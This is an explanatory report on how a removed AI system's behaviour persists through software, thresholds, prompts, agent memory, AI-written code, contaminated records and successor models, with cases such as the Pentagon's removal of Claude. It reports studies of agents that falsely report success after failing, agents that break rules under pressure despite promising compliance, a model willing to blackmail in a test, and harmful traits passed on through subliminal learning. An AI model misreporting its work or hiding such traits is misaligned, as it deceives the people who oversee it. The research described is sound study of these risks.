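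## Software, records and later models that carry the system's behavior

A caseworker who can still judge an application without the old AI program relies on the office's software and records, and the program may have shaped both. The next model the office buys may also have learned from the old program.

### Software that depends on the score

A *downstream process* is any later step, team or software that takes a system's output as its input. The standard description of the problems these processes cause is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper on maintaining machine learning systems at companies such as Google.

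An *undeclared consumer* is a downstream process that the system's owners do not know about. One can appear whenever other teams can read a file containing a model's predictions, because engineers working to a deadline use the most convenient data.

Suppose the benefits office's program saved its scores to a shared folder every night, and the city's housing department began using them to decide which tenants' rent support to review. If the housing software crashes when the office switches off the program, someone will call the office about it. But if the software keeps reading the last file, nobody notices, and tenants who scored high in the program's final week stay on the review list.

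Sculley and colleagues also describe *correction cascades*, in which engineers adapt a model to a slightly different problem by adding a second model that corrects its output, and sometimes a third that corrects the second. Suppose the fraud program scored seasonal workers 0.2 too high, so the appeals team's software subtracts 0.2 from their scores. If a replacement program scores seasonal workers correctly, the appeals software will still subtract 0.2 and make their scores too low. Engineers can fix this by removing the correction, but only if they remember that it exists.

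Organizations commonly guard against sudden changes by keeping a frozen copy of the old output until engineers have checked the new output. This prevents breakdowns, but an office that does it after removing a system is still using that system's scores.

### A better replacement and the 0.8 rule

A score is *calibrated* if it matches the real frequency, so that 80% of the applications that score 0.8 turn out to be fraudulent. Suppose the old program's scores were much too high, and the office sent every application above 0.8 to its investigators. The replacement ranks applicants in the same order, but its scores equal the real fraud rates:

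| Applications per week | Old score | New score | Fraudulent applications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 170 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 8.5 |

Under the old program, the rule sent 30 applications a week to the investigators, of which 17.5 were fraudulent on average. The new program is more accurate, but with its scores the same rule sends only 10 applications, of which 8.5 are fraudulent, so the office catches about half as much fraud.

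An engineer could lower the threshold to 0.4, or convert the new scores to the old scale so that every other program with a built-in 0.8 keeps working. After either repair, investigators receive exactly the people the old program would have sent. The persistence share, measured against the 12 referrals a week the office would have made without any program, is then 1. If nobody changes the rule, it is (10 − 12) / (30 − 12), or about −0.1.

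The staff who chose 0.8 probably thought they were investigating people who were very likely to be guilty, but the new scores show that 20 of the 30 were more likely to be innocent than guilty. A manager who saw a score of 0.45 might decide that it was too low to justify an investigation, but the manager won't see that score if it is converted to the old scale.

### Prompts written for another model

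Many newer systems use a large language model that follows written instructions, called a *prompt*. When an organization replaces the model, it usually keeps the prompt, and several recent studies have measured the effects.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models grade how well text passages answered search queries and compared their grades with human grades. With one fixed prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of passages and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. With a more structured prompt, agreement rose. A minor update between two Gemini models had a much smaller effect.

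Yu and colleagues report a 28.0% loss of correct grades when GPT-5 Mini replaced its predecessor under the first prompt. Their agreement figures imply that this is a percentage of all passages, which would make the loss nearly half of the predecessor's correct grades. Returning to an earlier version can also lose correct results. By the same measure, upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7%, while returning to Llama 3 lost 21.8% because the newer model was more accurate overall.

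An office that replaces its model should expect its written rules to survive better than habits that came from the model itself. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, checked 60 plausible requirements for tasks such as giving travel advice. They found that results got worse in 22.9% of comparisons between model versions, and that drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt left out.

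Two companies had less trouble replacing a model. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes a business search product whose prompts passed every test on GPT-4, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5. With new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that had to replace the model behind a customer-service product handling 5.3 million chats a month. The company rejected two candidates that could not reliably produce the required output format, but the old prompt worked surprisingly well on the others.

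Both companies judged the replacements against the old model's performance, which is sensible if the old model was good. But if a test counts one of the old model's errors as correct, engineers will rewrite the prompt until the new model makes the same error. Neither company reports that this happened.

Engineers also adjust prompts and software to a particular model's weaknesses, and evidence is mixed on whether these adjustments help other models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned for one model improved another's average performance in 31 of 49 pairings and worsened it in 16. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found an average accuracy loss of 1.4% on a language reasoning test. An engineer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) recalled that safeguards for a weak model "turned into shackles" once a stronger one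 arrived. Rebuilding Palantir's Maven, a military data system, involved similar work on a larger scale.

### What an agent remembers

An AI *agent* carries out tasks over many steps and often keeps notes on its past work. These notes can preserve an instruction the organization has withdrawn.

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, changed an agent's description of itself to favor quick, confident answers over careful ones. The agent stored memories of users who rewarded speed. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. On a scale for the quick style, the agent scored 7.0 with the new description and 5.4 after the restoration, compared with 2.0 for an agent that had never had the new description. Tallam's measure of what remained has the same form as the persistence share and equals (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68. The same calculation for thoroughness gives 0.94.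 However, the experiment used only five tasks, and another AI model did the scoring.

A new model can also use the notes an old model kept as its memory. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, had two models each turn 48 invented histories into notes, then answer questions from their own notes or the other's. Using the other model's notes raised one model's accuracy by 9.91 percentage points and lowered the other's by 13.28. Facts stored in a fixed format transferred almost perfectly. When the notes were poor, rewriting them without the original history never brought the new model back to 90% of its normal performance. An organization that keeps only a removed model's notes can't recover what the model left out of them.

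An agent's memory can also cause trouble when its tools change. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed agents' software tools without telling them. Agents with experience of the old tools mostly failed because they repeated their earlier commands, and then reported success. Agents new to the task mostly succeeded.

But an agent with the same memories can still behave differently when its model is replaced. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same role, rules and memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. Some changes of model, but not all, significantly affected how often the agent broke rules under pressure. All three models had answered beforehand that they would comply fully, so asking the agent would not have revealed the difference.

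### Code the model wrote

Software written by an AI model remains after the model is removed. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). This figure covers only new code, but a company that works this way for a few years will depend heavily on code from models it no longer uses.

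This code can preserve a mistake that the model made repeatedly, even though most of it will not make decisions the way the model did. If a coding model always treated a missing employment date as a gap in employment, the mistake would remain in every program it wrote to handle such dates, unless reviewers caught it. Old code can also do damage long after people have forgotten it. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code.

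### Records that the predictions changed

An organization's databases often record the old system's classifications as if they were accurate. These records, which Frimpong calls data debris, can mislead a new model even if its developers have never seen the old one.

Suppose 1,000 applicants to the benefits office have a long gap in employment, and 50 of them are committing fraud. The program flags 400 of the 1,000, and the office refuses all 400 and records the reason as fraud. In the records, the fraud rate for applicants with a gap is 40%, but the real rate is 5%. A new model trained on these records will learn the 40% rate.

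In medicine, the error can go the other way. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would die without extra treatment. Doctors give them the extra treatment, and only 20 die. A new model trained on the hospital's records will put the risk of death for such patients at 20%, which is correct only if they get the extra treatment. If the new model's lower scores lead doctors to give it to fewer of them, more will die.

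A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, expressed a model's average error in this situation as its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)} [ℓ(Z; θ)]

Here θ stands for the model's settings, Z for a case the model judges, ℓ for the size of its error on that case, and E for the average over all cases. D(θ) is the mix of cases and outcomes that occurs when the organization uses the model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this mix stays the same whatever the model predicts.

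A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produced gives the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to such a model if the predictions affect the data weakly enough and the error function has a suitable shape. But a stable model can still be wrong. If the benefits office's program predicts fraud in 40% of applicants with a gap, and its use produces records that show 40%, retraining will not expose the mistake.

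After an office removes a program, the data in its archive still reflect conditions under that program. A model trained on the archive learns those conditions and may be wrong about what will happen without the program.

Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, estimated how much a hospital's use of a predictive model degrades later models, using simulations based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two American medical centers. They set each model to catch 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. After the hospital had used a model and retrained it once, specificity fell by 9% to 39%. Specificity also fell by 8% to 15% in a new model for predicting deaths if the hospital had previously introduced a different model for kidney injury. The results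 vary widely because they depend on how often doctors follow the warnings and how well the treatment works, which Vaid and colleagues had to assume.

Adam and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, studied a problem closer to the one in the benefits office. When users accept a model's wrong prediction and record it as correct, a version retrained on those records learns to repeat the error, and errors can accumulate over several updates.

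The best protection is to collect some records that the model did not influence. Sculley and colleagues mention adding some randomness to decisions or keeping part of the data separate from the model. If the benefits office already keeps caseworkers in practice by having them decide a random sample of applications without the score, those decisions can also provide such records. The office has to collect the records while the program is running, because it cannot find out later what would have happened to applicants it refused.

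### Models that learn from earlier models

A *successor model* is a later model trained on, or tuned to match, an earlier model's outputs or records. Developers often create one deliberately through *distillation*, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". If the benefits office trained a student on the old program's scores, the student would learn the two cutoffs from the pattern in those scores.

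OpenAI's models inherited a harmless habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, they mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often, according to the company's *Where the goblins came from*. OpenAI had accidentally rewarded such metaphors while training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and filtered creature words out of its training data.

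Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of this habit, and that GPT-5.5 had the habit too. OpenAI explains that such habits can spread when developers reuse a model's outputs in later training. It is unclear how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from reused outputs and how much from the faulty reward.

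Filtering out the goblins works only if the habit is visible in the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a student model can pick up a trait from a teacher model's output even when that output seems unrelated to the trait. They told a teacher to love owls, had it continue lists of random-looking numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything else. They then trained a student on the numbers. The student named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterward. When the teacher tended toward harmful behavior, the student picked that up in the same way.

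The main condition for passing on traits is that the teacher and student start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves such a student closer to the teacher overall. In their experiments, the number lists did not transmit traits between unrelated models.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning can occur without a shared base model but is far stronger with one. They counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more than every student in a comparison group did. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students did, and their preference typically rose by 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% did,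 and their preference typically rose by 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests this is because the number patterns associated with a trait are partly specific to each model.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a low-compute technique that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also mostly disappeared when they questioned the student model under standing instructions that differed from those used in training.

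In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) likewise found a large gap between LoRA and full training. A student with the smallest LoRA add-on named the teacher's favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully trained student. LoRA makes subliminal learning easier but isn't essential to it, since full training also transmitted the preference when they used much more data, and Tang and colleagues observed the effect with full training too.

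The evidence from commercial models is less clear. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) investigated unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about dates and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. Both came largely from the teacher model. For some small sets of prompts, removing the teacher's answers did not eliminate these traits, but replacing them with another teacher's answers did. Engels and Nanda consider subliminal learning one of several possible explanations and do not know which examples carry the traits.

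A model trained on another model's outputs doesn't inherit all of its traits. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained American models on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that censors politically sensitive answers. The students got better at financial reasoning but were no more censored than before. The teacher and students came from different developers, so the result fits the finding that transfer is weak between models that don't share a base. The researchers work for a company that sells models of this kind, so it has an interest in the result.

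If a supplier builds its next version on the same base as the old one and trains it on the old one's outputs, an organization that upgrades is therefore more exposed to hidden inheritance than one that changes suppliers. Changing suppliers does not protect against ordinary copying, because any competent model can learn the old decisions from the organization's own records.

### What logs can reveal

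Some of these carriers leave evidence that an organization can look up, provided that it kept the right logs.

| Carrier | What a log can show | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undeclared consumers | Which accounts read the score file | Copies that people saved or forwarded |
| Thresholds and prompts | Who changed them and when | Whether they suit only the old model |
| AI-written code | Changes labeled as the model's work | Code that an engineer pasted in without a label |
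| Records | Which entries the program made | Human decisions that the score influenced |
| Successor models | Which model produced the training data | Anything a supplier does not disclose |
| Subliminal traits | That the student learned from a particular teacher | Which traits passed on, and through which examples |

For the last of these, the student model itself may be more informative than the logs. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that identified the hidden trait of nearly every student from its weights alone. However, the researchers had planted these traits, which were simple preferences such as a favorite animal. The method also requires the model's weights, which an organization that rents a model over the internet usually cannot access.

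Questioning the student is less reliable. Feng and colleagues found that many students did not name the teacher's animal when asked for their favorite, but still mentioned it in stories. A log of where the training data came from at least shows which later models to examine. Without one, even a court order to delete the original model could leave its successors in use.

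## How removals are delayed, evaded or followed by a similar system

An order to remove an AI system takes effect only when people carry it out. They may not do so if they find the system useful, have built their own work on it, expect the order to be reversed, or earn money by using it.

A delayed or evaded removal can look like residual influence. Suppose the benefits office announces that it has removed its score. The office approved 50% of applications with the score and would approve 70% without it. A month after the announcement it approves 60%, which gives a persistence share of (60 − 70) / (50 − 70) = 0.5. The same 60% could arise if half of the caseworkers still look up scores on an old laptop and approve 50%, while the other half approve 70%. In that case the score has no remaining influence on the caseworkers who stopped using it, and the office would need to take away the laptop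 rather than retrain the staff.

### Why managers keep old systems

Researchers who study business software use the term *discontinuance* for when an organization stops using a system. In *Impediments to Information Systems Replacement*, Furneaux and Wade (2017) surveyed 112 senior managers about replacing obsolete systems. Managers who saw more risk in replacing a system were less inclined to do it, and they saw more risk when the old system was complex or the organization had invested a lot in it.

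Their earlier survey of American and Canadian organizations had found no significant direct effect of past investment on plans to replace a system. The two results are compatible if past investment discourages replacement mainly by making it riskier, since each custom feature an organization has paid for could break during the change. In the earlier survey, managers were most inclined to replace a system that lacked capabilities they needed, was hard to get support for, or had few technical connections to other systems. *Determinants of packaged software discontinuance intentions*, a survey of 103 South African organizations, also found that poor performance and low integration were among the strongest predictors of plans to stop using a system.

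These surveys measured what managers intended to do about ordinary software that they were free to keep. "Poor performance" also means poor performance for the organization. A fraud-scoring system that wrongly refuses honest applicants can be fast, cheap and well supported, so a manager may have none of the usual reasons to replace it.

Polites and Karahanna (2013), in *Embeddedness of IS Habits*, describe research that attributes much of people's continued use of a system to habit instead of conscious intention. So a caseworker may resist a removal without being able to name anything the old program did better.

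A company may improve a system before replacing it. Mehrizi, Modol and Nezhad (2019), in *Intensifying to cease*, studied four software companies that moved their products from MS-DOS to Windows. The smallest had about ten clients and started a new product. A medium-sized company had many more clients, who kept asking for new features while the Windows version was years from ready. Its managers spent three years defending and improving the old product, and its programmers learned more about MS-DOS as a result. Phasing out the old product then took more than three years.

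Mehrizi and colleagues conclude that organizations often have to strengthen an old system for a while to keep it from collapsing too early. This is reasonable for office software, but strengthening a harmful AI system prolongs the harm and gives users new reasons to keep using it.

### The Defense Department and Claude

In 2026 the US Defense Department removed Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from its systems because of a contract dispute. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted an official who was considering a complete break with Anthropic but conceded that it would take "an orderly replacement".

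The department had good reason to expect trouble, because Claude was the first AI model approved for its classified networks and for a long time the only one. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, recalled a "whoa moment" when its leaders realized how much they depended on a single supplier (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). He worried that Claude might refuse a task in the middle of an operation.

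The removal took a little over seven months:

- **February 27.** President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported. He gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out.
- **March 3 to 5.** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars contractors from using its products in military work. Reuters dates the designation to March 3. The department announced it on March 5, according to Fortune's *pentagon officially defines anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).
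- **June.** The department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).
- **September 10.** Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The account is in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.
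- **October 5.** The BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, a story that Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carried in Spanish.

The department missed its end-of-August deadline by about five weeks. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) said that nobody had explained the delay, but a Reuters report that Air Force Times published in March gives some idea of the obstacles the department faced.

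Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. Developers were unhappy about losing the AI agents they had created to search large amounts of data. One official said staff were doing some of Claude's former work by hand in Excel. The official thought the change was wasteful but said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

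Maven, the Palantir platform that the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software as well as change the model. The head of a security company estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The department finished much sooner, so either the estimate was too high or officials sped up the process.

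### Waiting for a reversal

The chief information officer of one federal agency told Reuters about a plan to delay the phaseout, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors faced a similar choice between switching quickly to another supplier and withdrawing in a way that would let them return.

Waiting can be a sensible bet. Suppose that removing a system now costs 100, and that reinstalling it costs another 50 if the order is reversed. Waiting costs nothing if a reversal comes, but otherwise the organization has to rush the removal at a cost of 150. If *p* is the chance of a reversal, the expected costs are:

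remove now: 100 + 50p

wait: 150(1 − p)

Waiting is cheaper when p, the probability that the order is withdrawn, is above 0.25, so a manager who thinks withdrawal is that likely has little financial reason to hurry. Penalties for missing the deadline would change this, and so would counting the harm a defective system does in the meantime.

The courts gave managers some reason to hope. The department had designated Anthropic under two laws. A federal judge blocked one designation in August (Prior, *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban*, 2026), but on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Vincent reported in a later article for the news site DefenseScoop that seventeen former officials were still asking the appeals court to reconsider in late October, after the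 department had finished removing Claude.

### Conflicting accounts of the switch

It is unclear when Maven stopped using Claude. Michael claimed in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved off Claude "months ago". But several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude for intelligence work in early October, including in operations against Iran, according to a Taiwanese summary of the BBC's report (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). Both accounts could be true if the military was still using Claude outside the Maven and Palantir work.

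Accounts also differ on how well the change went. Michael called it "great" and said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that Claude had "already been replaced" and that operations had not suffered (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael had pushed for the change, and Palantir sells Maven to the military, a conflict of interest that Belfiore (2026) pointed out in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*.

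Many of the critics who spoke to Reuters in March were not neutral either, since they already preferred Claude, and they were describing the first few weeks. In September, another official told DefenseScoop that they paid for Claude privately and did in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. That official's main complaint was that the department's own AI platform could not build agents or connect to email, so model quality did not explain the whole gap. Nobody has published a comparison of the military's work before and after the switch.

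The case is good evidence of delay and rebuilding, but it doesn't show whether Claude's behavior continued after its removal, because nobody has reported comparing the new models' outputs with Claude's. The lock-in also wasn't extreme. The department considered Claude "deeply embedded" but replaced it in about seven months during a war, with a direct order from the president and three large suppliers ready to take over. A benefits office with one supplier and no such pressure might take much longer.

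### Getting around Italy's ChatGPT ban

People who can't delay a removal may be able to evade it. On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to those concerns.

The first estimate of the damage from Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban came from Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023). *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* compared over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for sharing code. It reported that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered, but this figure covers only releases, the finished versions of software that programmers publish. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organization, the daily chance of publishing a release fell by about 1.2 percentage points, from an average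 of 2.4%. Broader measures of output showed no significant change.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a later version that replaced this paper, reached a different conclusion. It used data on over 36,000 programmers and added Spain to the comparison. Experienced programmers' output fell only slightly, on routine tasks such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days, and the quality of their work rose. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

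*Beyond Code* (2025) instead found that productivity in Italy fell 8.7% during the first week. The studies therefore disagree on whether the ban did harm, and the often-repeated 50% figure is the weakest of the three results.

The studies agree more about evasion. Italians searched more for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and Kreitmeir and Raschky also found more use of Tor, a tool for anonymous browsing. These data cover the whole population, so they do not show how many programmers got around the ban. Programmers could also legally switch to GitHub Copilot, Claude or Google's Bard.

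A return to normal output can therefore mean that people adapted to working without AI, switched to another AI, or never stopped using ChatGPT. Only adapting to work without AI would show that they had recovered from losing the tool. The ban also came just over four months after ChatGPT's release, too soon for most organizations to have rebuilt their work around it.

### Mammograms and the money for using software

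Sometimes an organization keeps a system because an outside body pays for its use. One example is computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. American regulators approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, raised its payments for the software in 2002. By 2008, clinics were using it on about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

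Computer-aided detection software did little for patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms that radiologists read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and the rate of false alarms was almost the same. Among radiologists who worked both ways, using the software was associated with missing more cancers.

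A clinic that dropped the software would have lost the extra payment, whatever its doctors thought of the results. Payment was probably not the only reason clinics kept the software, since they might also have feared a lawsuit over a cancer it would have marked. But the case shows why poor performance may not be enough to end a system's use. If the insurer pays per scan and nobody pays for accuracy, the clinic has no financial reason to change its practice until the insurer changes its rules.

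### Forty campaigns against algorithms

When a system harms people outside the organization that uses it, the pressure to stop using it often has to come from outside too. Johnson and colleagues searched three databases of AI incidents, news coverage and research papers for campaigns to end the use of an algorithm, and asked experts for more. They chose 40 algorithms from fields such as policing, hiring and health care, built a timeline for each, and looked for common patterns.

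They divide the process into six phases, which can overlap or repeat:

1. **Discovery.** People learn that the algorithm exists or that it does harm.
2. **Diagnosis.** Critics gather evidence, for example by testing the algorithm or requesting public records.
3. **Dissemination.** They publicize their findings through protests, social media or the press.
4. **Dialogue.** The algorithm's owner responds, often at first by denying the problem.
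5. **Decision.** The owner or a public authority keeps, repairs or abandons the algorithm.
6. **Death.** The owner moves away from the algorithm, and people it harmed seek redress.

Critics were more likely to get a problem fixed or an algorithm abandoned when they made their complaints public than when they settled them in private. Oregon's human services department had been working on a tool for screening child welfare reports for four years, but decided to drop it two weeks after an Associated Press story.

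Owners chose to end most of the 24 abandoned algorithms. When critics had to go to court, the process took years. In Idaho, an algorithm had cut some people's home care, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before reaching a settlement.

Redress was rare. Idaho guaranteed the affected people their original budgets, and the Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family falsely accused of benefits fraud because of an algorithm. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut, but nothing to hundreds of others in a similar position. Employers did not reconsider resumes that a hiring algorithm had rejected.

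These figures do not mean that 60% of campaigns succeed. Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public documentation, which favors campaigns that attracted attention. Some of the algorithms were never used, and a product counts as abandoned if a single customer gave it up. PredPol, for example, is on the list although its maker, later renamed Geolitica, kept many other customers. The policing technology company SoundThinking acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and was still maintaining versions of the prediction software when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

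### When a replacement continues the old behavior

A replacement is most likely to repeat the old system's decisions when the organization still wants those decisions. Some owners in Johnson and colleagues' study valued their algorithms for overriding leasing agents or nurses who had "too much empathy" to raise rents or cut care. If a court bans such an algorithm over a legal technicality, its owner will look for another that produces the same rents or cuts. An owner that wanted accurate assessments, however, has no reason to reproduce an error it discovered in the old system.

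Compatibility can have the same effect without anyone intending it. One of the large companies that Mehrizi and colleagues studied built its Windows products to support its customers' old data, functions and the connections between them. The work took seven years, three more than planned, and the production manager complained that the company had to "replicate the same old monster". Similarly, if a benefits office asks for a new program that fits its old risk bands and thresholds, that program may produce the same refusals as the old one.

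The old behavior is more likely to end when the new system has a different goal. Epic makes a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. After outside researchers found flaws in the model, Epic changed both the data it used and the outcome it predicted. Epic also recommended training the model on each hospital's own data, which should reduce errors caused by differences between hospitals. But that data could still reflect the old model's influence if doctors had acted on its warnings.

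An organization can also end the old behavior by returning to human judgment. After courts ruled against algorithms that set people's care hours, officials rushed to train human assessors. The training was slow and expensive, but assessors who examine each person afresh need not reproduce the algorithm's cuts, unless someone gives them its old budgets as a target.

A new system can make decisions similar to the old one's without having been influenced by it. Suppose the benefits office replaces its program with one that refuses many of the same people. Those refusals are residual influence if the office chose the second program because it fit the first one's thresholds, or if the supplier copied the first one's outputs, but not if the office would have bought the second program without ever using the first. The applicants are equally badly off either way, but a better removal of the first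 program would have helped them only if the refusals were residual influence.

The Defense Department's reason for leaving Anthropic suggests which behavior the department wanted to change. It objected to Anthropic's limits on use and feared refusals, so it had reason to choose suppliers that accepted its terms. It had no complaint about how Claude sorted intelligence or identified possible targets, and it wanted the new models to do the same work. If Claude made systematic errors in that work, the dispute gave nobody a reason to look for them before the replacements took over.

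## Finding and undoing what the system left behind

Unlike the Defense Department, an organization that removes an AI system because of a defect has a reason to look for errors the system left behind. *Decommissioning* is the planned work of removing a system and dealing with what it leaves behind. Some of this work has to happen before the organization switches the system off, because some of the evidence can disappear with it.

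### The order of the work

The benefits office first needs to save the logs, including each applicant's score, the facts the program used, the program's version at the time and the caseworker's decision. Otherwise it can't tell later which refusals the score may have influenced. If a supplier runs the program on its own servers, the office could lose these records on the day the contract ends.

The office can then list its downstream processes. Access logs show which accounts read the score file. To find processes the logs don't show, engineers sometimes run a "scream test", in which they turn an output off for a few hours and wait for complaints. The test would miss the housing department's software from the earlier example, because that software keeps working with the last file. Replacing the file with one that no program can read would expose it.

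Next, someone has to compare today's forms, meeting agendas, staffing targets and thresholds with those from before the program, and ask whether the office would want each change if the score had never existed. The office would probably drop the mandatory risk band from the case form, but it might decide to keep the three fraud investigators and give them other work.

Comparing documents can't reveal cutoffs that nobody wrote down. To find those, the office can have caseworkers judge pairs of invented files without the program. The files in each pair are identical except that one applicant was out of work for five months and the other for seven. If caseworkers approve 70% of the first kind and 40% of the second, they are probably still applying the six-month cutoff. Staff from an office that never had the program should judge the same pairs for comparison, since anyone might be a little warier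 of the longer gap. Asking caseworkers whether the score still affects them is much less reliable, because people misjudge this, as Glickman and Sharot found.

The office should mark the records that the program affected, and keep them. Engineers can then leave those records out when they train a later model, and an applicant can still find an old refusal and contest it. The office should also mark decisions by caseworkers who had seen the program's score.

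The last job is to reopen past decisions, which few of the organizations in Johnson and colleagues' 40 cases did. The office can estimate how many refusals were wrong by reviewing a random sample. Suppose it refused 15,000 applications while it used the program, and 60 of the 200 sampled were wrong. It should then expect about 4,500 wrong refusals in total, and almost certainly more than 3,000. The reviewers should not see the score or the original decision, and they should not be the caseworkers who learned the cutoffs, who would tend to confirm their own mistakes.

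### Frimpong's checklist

Frimpong's proposed AI Debris Decommissioning Protocol is the fullest published checklist for this work. It has 13 steps and lists the evidence an auditor could ask for at each one.

| Step | What the organization does | Examples of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Decides formally to withdraw the system | Criteria for withdrawal, signed authorization |
| 1 | Freezes the record of the system's decisions | Archived outputs, decision logs, snapshots of data |
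| 2 | Records what the system was for and how people used it | Deployment map, list of user roles |
| 3 | Reviews incidents and near misses | Incident register, summary of root causes |
| 4 | Checks data for contamination | Report on where data came from, version history |
| 5 | Looks for routines that depend on the system | Comparison of procedures before and after |
| 6 | Assesses what staff can still do | Interviews, review of decision quality |
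| 7 | Looks for lasting distrust and exclusion | Complaints, analysis of who lost access |
| 8 | Keeps a way to challenge past decisions | Appeals channel, timeline for resolving cases |
| 9 | Names someone responsible for remaining risks | Named officer, map of responsibilities |
| 10 | Makes corrections | Revised procedures, proof of retraining |
| 11 | Tells the public what went wrong and what changed | Public notice, briefings |
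| 12 | Stores the lessons | After-action review, new contract clauses |

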